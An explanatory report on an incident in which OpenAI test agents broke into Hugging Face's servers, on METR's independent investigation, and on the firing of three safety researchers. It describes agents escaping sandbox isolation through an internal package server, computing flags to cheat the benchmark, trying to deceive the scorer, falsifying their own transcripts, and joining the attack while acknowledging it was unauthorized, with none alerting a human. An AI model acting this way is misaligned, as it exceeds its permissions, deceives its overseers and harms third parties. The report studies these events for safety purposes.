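# METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

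## The hack, the organisations and the people

In July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, to study the agents' behaviour, and METR published its findings on August 26. About five weeks later it became public that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, and they called this a pretext. On October 23 Korbak and Balesni gave their first interview since the dismissals, in a public-radio broadcast by Roose and Newton (2026), *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*.

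### The organisations

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and also trains research models that it never intends to release. One of these research models did most of the breaking in. The company's safety staff try to find out whether its models follow human intentions, and to catch them when they do not. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their October open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three of the bodies that oversee this work: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

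ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) calls Hugging Face an "AI development hub and marketplace". Users upload models and datasets, and the company's servers process the datasets automatically. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset that caused one of the processing machines to run their code.

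METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) concentrates on the risk that people lose control of AI, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It is an outside assessor, an organisation that examines an AI company's models, safeguards or incidents without working for the company. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the hack with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked as a METR contractor. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which does research on AI safety (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the report, but it depends on good working relations with the companies it examines because it gets access by their invitation.

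### Agents and the records they leave

An agent is an AI model that works on a task by itself over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. The agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, sometimes for days. A company can start thousands of agents from a single model, each with its own task, so the number of agents doesn't show how many different models took part. During tests, OpenAI confines agents to sandboxes, which *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) defines as isolated virtual computers in the cloud.

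A present-day model writes out reasoning for itself before it acts or answers. This text, called its chain of thought, is usually clipped and informal. For example, in May, two months before the break-in, an agent in training was missing a file and left a note asking other agents for it. Its chain of thought included the words "Could communicate by uploading note". A transcript is the record of one agent's actions, their results and its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

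The reasoning matters because actions alone are often ambiguous. A command that uploads a file looks the same whether the agent is doing its job or secretly sending data out, and the sentence written just before it may show which. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well people or programs can tell what a model is doing, mainly by reading its chain of thought. A company can lose it if a model starts to reason in a form nobody can read, or if its written reasoning stops matching what it does. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the monitorability of the most advanced models is already degrading, and they quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to the same effect.

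### The break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each of its 898 tasks presents a piece of software with one specified flaw, which the agent must use to reach a hidden piece of data called the flag. A program called the scorer decides whether the agent has passed. OpenAI runs tests like this to learn what its models could do if misused, so it switches off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents had been instructed to attack the software in the tasks, not Hugging Face.

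In the second week of July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym. Each agent had a sandbox with no direct internet access and no permitted way to reach the other agents, but it could install software from Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI. Agents that were stuck on their tasks discovered that they could use this server as a message board and make it send requests to the internet for them. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and passed them on. The next day, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and over that weekend they spread through several of the company's clusters of machines, collecting more credentials. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, roughly 700 agents had joined in without any person telling them to.

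Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. When Hugging Face announced it on July 16, its staff had analysed a log of more than 17,000 events but still did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on July 19, and that alarm was about agents working their way into OpenAI's own research systems. Staff connected the two intrusions on July 20, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had been responsible.

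Wijk and colleagues attributed about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased research model that they call HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". In its August account, OpenAI calls what is evidently the same model "Internal Model 1". The other 5% or so of the agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

The three parties' accounts rest on different evidence. Hugging Face used the logs of its own servers. OpenAI drew on its internal systems and used outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding. The METR and Redwood investigators read the agents' messages and transcripts. Of the three parties, only these investigators worked for neither company, though nearly everything they read came through OpenAI.

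### The three researchers

Most of the public information about the three researchers' careers comes from their own letter. Press reports confirm the parts most relevant here, particularly Korbak's role with METR.

Tomek Korbak wrote his doctorate on using reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to make language models behave as intended. He then worked at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. At OpenAI he worked on chain-of-thought monitorability. He co-wrote the company's safety strategy and looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability in the Astra models, the generation OpenAI was preparing for release over the summer. He was METR's technical point of contact during the investigation of the hack, so his job included talking to outsiders about a sensitive incident.

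Mikita Balesni worked in outside assessment before joining OpenAI. In 2023 he was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of something its developers did not intend. According to the letter, he was among the first to notice that models had begun to recognise when they were being tested, which can make test results less reliable. At OpenAI he worked on alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), on monitorability, and on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable.

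Jasmine Wang was an intern on OpenAI's policy research team in 2019 and later led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. She returned to OpenAI in 2025 and co-led its safety cases programme. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases, and an operator must make one before it may run a plant. A safety case for an AI model might argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, or that it is able to but specified safeguards would stop it. The case would include the tests that support the claim.

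Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, calls Wang a programme manager, while most headlines refer to "three researchers". The descriptions are compatible. The other two worked on the Hugging Face investigation, but Wang did not, so an explanation of the dismissals based entirely on METR's investigation does not account for hers.

The letter credits her with the term "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. After the hack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for pacing. Before joining OpenAI, Wang, Korbak and Balesni had together started a position paper, written with people from across the industry, that called chain-of-thought monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

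### From the report to the dismissals

For some weeks after METR's report, OpenAI seemed to be becoming more open to outside scrutiny. On September 12 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside assessors more access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on September 22 the company published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives OpenAI time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. News of the dismissals came on October 1. The letter of October 8 places them in the previous week, so they happened in the last days of September or on October 1. In November OpenAI nevertheless began a pilot with four organisations, including METR, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

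| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 7–13 | Agents taking ExploitGym escape their isolation and, from July 11, attack Hugging Face, which shuts them out on July 13 | Wijk and colleagues |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI |
| July 29 | METR and OpenAI agree on an independent investigation | Wijk and colleagues |
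| August 26 | METR publishes its report, and OpenAI its own | OpenAI |
| September 12 | Altman promises outside assessors wider access | NPR |
| September 22 | OpenAI publishes its principles for outside assessments | Constantin |
| October 1 | The *Wall Street Journal* first reports the dismissals | Forlini |
| October 8 | The three researchers publish their letter | Forlini |
| October 9 | OpenAI replies in public, citing a "breach of trust" | ABC News |
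| October 23 | Public radio broadcasts the interview with Korbak and Balesni | Roose and Newton |
| November 16 | OpenAI announces its first embedded assessments | OpenAI |

### What is in dispute

It is undisputed that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the published explanation of why they did so has changed. In its July announcement, OpenAI said the models were so fixed on solving ExploitGym that they set out to steal the solutions. A month later, the METR and Redwood investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that many had already obtained their flags by cheating. Cotra, speaking to Axios, compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can swap it. OpenAI's August account also gives the scorer a large role, so the two sides now agree more closely. The remaining doubt is about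 the records. Three people had six days to review far more material than they could read, so they relied on AI agents to read most of it, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI and the researchers dispute the reasons for the dismissals. An OpenAI spokesperson cited mishandled information and broken trust in a statement to CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the three had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside safety organisation, an account relayed the same day in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). The researchers deny wrongdoing and say they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI has not published the particulars,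 so outsiders are left comparing its general description with the researchers' detailed denial.

The broadest question is whether outside audits work, because the answer does not depend on who was right about the dismissals. METR's investigation went ahead because OpenAI allowed it, and it produced findings that had not been public before. Korbak had seen that process from the company's side, and by October he and Balesni were saying such audits were not going well. The November pilot has not settled the argument. Altman had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that.

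## How METR's investigation was set up

On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms of METR's investigation the next day, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt started work at OpenAI at 6:30 that evening. The terms fell well short of the proposal, and much of the later argument over the investigation's independence concerns the difference between the two.

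### METR's proposal

METR wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave, and to investigate the worst of them in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which it published in May with material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped their sandboxes, and some had made up results.

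Under the proposal, investigators would establish which models took part in an incident, under what conditions, and with which safeguards running. They would trace how the agents' reasoning developed, check for deception and collusion, and ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Because training by reward can strengthen habits that nobody intended, METR also wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had caused the behavior and whether the developer's planned remedy would fix it.

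Investigators would need extensive access to do all of this. They would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to run classifiers (AI models that read and label each record) over the training data to see how often similar incidents had happened during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers train a model without part of the training data and see how its behaviour changes.

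METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but said a narrower one could come first and give the public some basic facts sooner. METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower investigation of this kind.

### The seven questions

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Slightly shortened from the list that Wijk and colleagues give, they were:

1. Which models took part in the attack? Did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing, and were any of them never meant for release?
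2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did different agents collaborate to a significant extent, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions have close counterparts in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh is reasonable, since a badly designed test may push agents towards cheating, but it also makes it easier to shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

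The agreement omitted three topics that were in the proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. It also excluded anything else outside the seven questions, so the investigators could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate.

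One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain why so many of them accepted assignments from agents they met on the message board. Wijk and colleagues mention this possibility but did not investigate it because training was out of scope.

OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. It said it picked June 26 because that was when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the package server, and July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had no remit to check whether a model had gained such access earlier. Almost all their records came from July 7 or later.

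The investigation therefore did not cover two things that OpenAI described in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators also did not examine whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. Several researchers told them that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, which the investigators noted in a footnote.

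OpenAI dealt with the excluded subjects in its own review. In a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted in July, the company promised a review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the advisers also helped identify changes in technology, policies and procedures, and the work of METR and Redwood informed OpenAI's own analysis. OpenAI read every version that the investigators submitted, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their task.

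### Three visits

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board. The copy held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to fit into entries. It arrived late on the last day, so the investigators had very little time to examine it.

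They left on the night of July 31 with a partly written draft. OpenAI sent it to their own accounts the next morning, and they spent the day finishing it. In the version they submitted that evening, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the datasets were or how OpenAI had put them together.

OpenAI sent comments on August 2 and invited the investigators back to settle these doubts. The following night, they sent OpenAI a detailed list of further data that would show whether they had seen all the activity relevant to the attack. They described the list as optional and were happy to go ahead with the data they had, as long as they could state clearly what might be missing. OpenAI chose to have them go ahead without the further data, saying it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct everything on the list.

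The investigators therefore spent most of the second visit, on August 5 and 6, understanding existing material. OpenAI explained that it had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains. The investigators worked out roughly when each action had happened, decoded many of the files that agents had exchanged, and began to match messages with the agents that had written and read them.

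This matching showed that the investigators' transcripts were incomplete. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to any of their 285 or so transcripts. In their next version, submitted on August 7, they warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and reported on August 12 that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity. By then it had collected a more complete set, and it invited the investigators back to analyse it. The investigators sent a revised list of what they would need to verify that set, and OpenAI agreed to supply most of it.

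On the third visit, August 15 and 16, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI had included every ExploitGym transcript from the two models between July 7 and 13 that contained the address of the main message board. Of these, 1,074 came from HPIM and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Selecting transcripts by a fixed rule leaves the company much less room to decide which agents matter. Some of the transcripts were already in the earlier batch, so the total came to about 1,300.

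With nearly complete records, the investigators could follow the agents' large joint projects from start to finish. They learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, so a report based on the first two visits would have missed one of the main findings. They wrote up the new material over the next three days. Between August 1 and August 21 they submitted six versions, and OpenAI responded four times. Its last redactions and edits came on August 24, two days before publication.

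### Access, credits and staff

The completed investigation matched METR's proposal on transcripts and interviews much better than on experiments.

| Access in METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly for analysing records; no access to HPIM |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, close to complete for July 7–13 |
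| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Classifiers over the training data | None, because training was out of scope |
| Ablation tests | None, because training was out of scope |

The most serious restriction was that the investigators could not prompt HPIM, the model behind nearly all of the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Locking away a model that has just broken into another company is easy to defend, but it meant that the investigators could only read what HPIM had done. They could not run experiments, such as giving it only tasks that were possible to see whether it still cheated.

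They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They had to ask OpenAI for records, and OpenAI decided what it could supply.

METR took no payment, but its standard policy allows it to accept free API credits, which let it use a company's models without being billed. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days, mostly on the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that read the transcripts. OpenAI's filters against hacking interfered with the work at first, so the company provided a version of the model without them. It also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. The investigation therefore depended on OpenAI for its tools as well as its evidence. Wijk and colleagues write that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time without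 AI assistance.

The nine researchers gave their impressions of the agents' behaviour and explained how OpenAI had assembled the datasets. An OpenAI staff member worked with the investigators to confirm that the 18.8 million entries in the server's cache that did not follow the agents' usual message format were not messages. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions so that the investigators could test their estimates, and its researchers pointed out some passages in the transcripts worth reading.

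This list gives some idea of what a technical point of contact does, which was Korbak's role. Outsiders who cannot search a company's systems need somebody inside who understands their questions, can find the right data or colleague, and can explain the results. The job involves giving outsiders non-public material with the company's permission. Wijk and colleagues attribute the help to "OpenAI" or to unnamed researchers, so it is unclear how much of it Korbak did himself. It is also unclear whether he had any say over redactions.

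### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR and Redwood could broadly describe the scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other information that was not already public. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording to indicate what kind of information was missing.

In the published text, a note in square brackets marks where OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used HPIM. "[big]" replaces part of several agents' names. OpenAI also removed technical details of how the agents' virtual machines reset themselves. The usual reason given is intellectual property.

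For redactions that might be too sensitive even to describe, Wijk and colleagues relied on what they call a redaction summary statement at the top of the report. In it they say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

The statement works as a check because the investigators must be able to sign it honestly. If OpenAI had removed a damaging finding and refused to let the text mention the gap, they would have had to replace the statement with a warning or leave it out. OpenAI could still have kept the finding secret, but readers who knew the arrangement would have concluded that it had withheld something important. This presumably depends on the initial agreement about describing the terms, since the statement would not work as a check if OpenAI could rewrite it.

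The check covers only redactions, so it offers no assurance about records that the investigators never saw. It also tests only whether the redacted information mattered to the investigators' conclusions, which concern seven questions over 18 days. The redaction of a detail about HPIM's training could therefore pass even if that detail mattered a great deal to other researchers. OpenAI also commented on more than redactions, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

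OpenAI set a separate limit on quotations from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators' private report to the company had more than 100 verbatim passages, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public report, again citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other passages and put the paraphrases in curly braces, with angle brackets around any words whose meaning they were unsure of.

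Even so, the limit kept some evidence from readers. Just after finding a powerful new way to falsify its transcript, one agent reasoned about whether this could make a cheat look legitimate. That passage was not among the thirty, and the investigators were too uncertain about its meaning to paraphrase it. They reported only that the agent seemed unsure whether the plan would work. With the original words, outsiders could have tried to interpret the passage themselves.

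### The dispute over independence

Some readers thought these terms meant the report couldn't be called independent. One critic, who praised the investigators' work, argued that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent. OpenAI could cut text it disliked, and if the report displeased it, it could stop the free credits, restrict access or invite nobody after the next incident. The critic thought the company was getting the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. Another reader thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, and asked why nobody from outside was investigating the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems.

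The critic's proposal was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air accidents. Airlines and aircraft makers give the board records and technical help, but the board decides what to examine and publishes its findings without needing their approval. If AI companies would not voluntarily give a neutral investigator the same access and editorial freedom, the critic wanted a law requiring them to do so for incidents above a set level of severity.

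METR accepted weaker terms partly because it depends on companies inviting it in, and it does not want a company that shares bad news to regret doing so. Wijk and colleagues write that concerns such as the risk that they might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They also thought it very valuable for outsiders to arrive early, while the company was still working out what had happened, and they found OpenAI's staff forthcoming. In a summary that Greenblatt posted the day after publication, Wijk and colleagues call the sharing of transcripts and access to staff "an excellent precedent".

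The admission is honest, and it is also the critics' best evidence. Air-accident investigators do not have to worry that a blunt paragraph will keep them from investigating the next crash. Outsiders cannot tell how much this worry affected the public report, because they cannot compare it with the longer private one.

Even so, the published text reads as damaging to OpenAI. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi, 2026) was disappointed by OpenAI's own report, which he thought mostly confirmed what people already knew, but he found METR's far more alarming. OpenAI allowed the publication of an account of hundreds of its agents organising themselves to cheat. It also twice invited the investigators back when their data proved inadequate, and the second invitation led them to the falsified transcripts.

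The critics are right that OpenAI controlled the terms of the investigation, as the sequence of visits shows, but that alone does not make the findings wrong. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, METR would have had only a draft without confident conclusions, and it would have had no way to demand more.

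## What the agents' messages and transcripts showed

Ajeya Cotra recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast that when the investigators arrived at OpenAI, they guessed that about three models were involved. The records instead showed that about 1,200 agents from separate sandboxes had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face.

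Most of the agents taking the test never found the message board. The great majority of those that found it had test tasks with no solution.

### Tasks without a solution

*ExploitGym* (2026) builds its tasks from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. This makes the test realistic, but it also means some tasks are broken. A flaw may crash a program without letting an attacker take data from it, and it's often hard to tell whether a given flaw can be used to do more. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve with the specified flaw, a figure Cotra attributes to the benchmark's developers.

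One broken task went to the agent that later started the main message board. The agent named itself PHASEONE10841 after the task. The program it had to attack throws away the faulty component's output, so the flaw could never lead to the flag. The agent worked this out after some hours.

The instructions warned that any other approach would fail, which left no other legitimate route. HPIM, the model behind most of the agents, was also unlikely to give up. OpenAI had trained it to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work", as CyberScoop quotes the company, and to collaborate with other agents.

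The tasks concern existing software, so agents that got stuck often thought of downloading other versions of it or looking online for instructions. This led them to Artifactory, OpenAI's package server, where they noticed traces of other agents doing the same.

Agents had found each other on the server before, and a transcript from June 26 shows some of them leaving notes there. Their heavy use of the server caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on July 6, which wiped the notes, and let the tests restart the next day. By the afternoon of July 8, agents had set up a new message board. That evening PHASEONE10841, unaware of that board, started another with a message asking for ideas about its task. One newcomer reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

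OpenAI had asked whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the misbehaviour, and Wijk and colleagues describe several ways it did. Impossible tasks lead agents to search widely for cheats, and tasks about existing software point them towards the package server. It's less clear whether the hacking theme made matters worse. Cotra saw no particular evidence that it did, and pointed to a biology task in OpenAI's account in which an agent that lacked a necessary tool also broke out of its sandbox. But she accepted that settling the question would take new runs with other kinds of impossible task.

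Some readers of the report wanted ExploitGym retired anyway. Broken tasks explain why the agents looked for a way to cheat, but not why they continued for days after finding one.

### A cheat that would have worked

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that the others could calculate their flags instead of capturing them. Another agent, whose task was solvable, then captured its real flag and confirmed that the calculated one matched. Within four hours of the board's creation, the agents had a cheat that worked for every task.

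The agents held back because they expected the scorer to catch them. They had read the ExploitGym paper and published versions of the scorer's code, and concluded that an AI model would search each transcript for the first appearance of the flag and fail any agent that had obtained it in the wrong way. This was a sensible reading of the published material, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check. Any of the agents could therefore have submitted a calculated flag and passed, which Cotra calls "the dramatic irony of this story".

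The mistaken belief also led agents to think that, because the scorer might look for the flag's first appearance, merely seeing the calculated flag would ruin their chances, even if they later found a legitimate-looking solution. They called this being "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag.

The agents therefore spent much of the next two days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. Some built altered, solvable versions of their target programs and tried to make the test load them. Others tried to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, or developed ways to falsify their own transcripts. By July 13, none of them had found a general way past the scorer.

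The agents had no easy way to discover their mistake. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so an agent that passed with a calculated flag could not have told the others.

### PHASEONE[big] and its recruits

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget (the amount of work an agent may do before its run ends). It asked for notes, and PHASEONE10841 put its research findings in a file and handed them over. The new agent named itself PHASEONE[big] to distinguish itself from PHASEONE10841.

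PHASEONE[big] noticed that many agents were duplicating each other's work and decided to delegate, though no person had put it in charge. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to other agents. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

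Its work on the scorer is an example. An agent called 49903 had realised that an agent could leave a trap when it submitted its answer that would send a message to the board when the scorer read the answer. The trap could not help the agent that set it, because that agent would no longer be running. A faulty trap could also disrupt the scoring and make the agent fail its task.

On July 9 several agents near the end of their budgets tried the idea. They learned little from their traps except that something had read the flag, and interest faded. PHASEONE[big] then revived the project. It appointed a series of agents as leaders and told them to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. The attempts on July 10 seem to have failed. Early the next morning a recruit called URI23816B, with technical help from at least half a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that started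 the scorer.

That is a small discovery for two days' work, but an agent working alone could not have made it, because the evidence appears only after the agent has stopped.

Some recruits needed persuading. EARLY[big], which still had a very large budget, objected that ending its run would forfeit its chance of success. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it eventually reasoned that, as a poisoned agent, it had almost nothing to lose: "Sacrifice rational." The investigators found this case late and could not establish how the experiment went.

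In the project to replace target programs, a volunteer had to take down its own target and see whether an altered version came back. If none did, the volunteer would almost certainly fail. KAM1196A promised to try this and then asked for a two-hour delay. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was poisoned anyway and that the information would save hundreds, adding "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote in its reasoning that its "gut" was against the idea but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

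In an earlier experiment, an agent called 53927 agreed to try something that might crash it beyond recovery. Its transcript ends immediately afterwards. Within about ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings not to repeat the test.

These agents were willing to give up only so much for the group. Most volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or believed they had been poisoned. Minutes before submitting, even 49903, which had invented the traps, removed its own because it judged that the extra information wasn't worth the risk. EARLY[big] and KAM1196A had more to lose than they thought, since both could still have passed by submitting a calculated flag.

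Agents on the board also developed rules. They claimed ownership of shared resources, asked others to hold off, and gave them time to veto risky plans. In one team, an agent found that a shared file had vanished while its owner was silent. The agent announced a countdown and restored the file when no one objected. The owner later thanked it. Elsewhere an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes on a riskier plan and then went ahead. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents published keys that day.

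Until their last visit, the investigators couldn't tell how much of this talk was real coordination and how much was what Cotra calls "weird play-acting". Many of the orders turned out to have effects.

### From the scorer to Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. On July 9 PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there of records from another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym that shares many of its tasks. It thought the records might be useful and asked whether anyone had credentials. The next day an agent called 38148c found some. At this stage several agents simply requested access to private datasets, and a few of the requests succeeded.

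Early on July 11, 38148c found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private files. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging Face, and new coordinators were dividing the work into "lanes".

PHASEONE[big] took only a limited part. It sent some agents to find out whether the test's target programs were running on Hugging Face's machines, where the board might be able to replace them. The agents found no sign of this, and PHASEONE[big] seems not to have pursued it further.

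At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the attack lost most of its force. Nobody has explained why they stopped, but the investigators think an external process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents a day later.

The board had been able to produce the answer to any task for more than two days before the attack, and many agents were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Both points count against the common explanation in July that the models had broken in "to steal the answers" to their test, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* put it.

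The agents' reasoning supports the same conclusion. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
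| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each of the 100 agents, it chose the scorer for around 60 and solutions or records for roughly 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives are hard to separate because a record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution and might also reveal how the scorer had judged that attempt. The evidence supports the scorer as the most common main motive, but 89 of the agents were also looking for solutions or records.

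Many agents had no definite plan. JAN183411, which became one of the attack's leading coordinators, reasoned that old logs might contain something new and that it had enough budget to "help broader ecosystem".

### What the agents wrote about the rules

The investigators used AI classifiers to search between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew the attack was not part of their task. They found that agents often acknowledged that their behaviour was unintended. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". The investigators found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was allowed.

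Awareness rarely stopped the agents from joining the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it started, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to the agents' belief that the board's research would be broadly useful and their general inclination to help their peers. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

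Almost all the agents were copies of one model working under similar instructions, so one agent's decision is a good guide to the next one's. The 90% is therefore not equivalent to nearly 500 people separately making the same choice. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, said "it's like one guy, really". He now thinks he underrated how much this weakens the hope that some member of a large group will object or inform on the others.

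One agent saw that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious, and refused to take part. A different agent chose not to use a key that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines, but otherwise continued the attack.

In another case, an agent planned to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board for consent, in case this counted as social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access. 38148c, which had found the credentials and would soon open the way into Hugging Face's servers, vetoed the plan, and the agent complied.

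Such objections had little effect on the outcome because there were always other agents to do the work. OpenAI also said that some agents objected on ethical grounds and others carried on in their place, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*.

No agent is known to have alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another recognised a massive security breach but saw no user to notify, although by then the agents had access to the open internet and could have sent an email.

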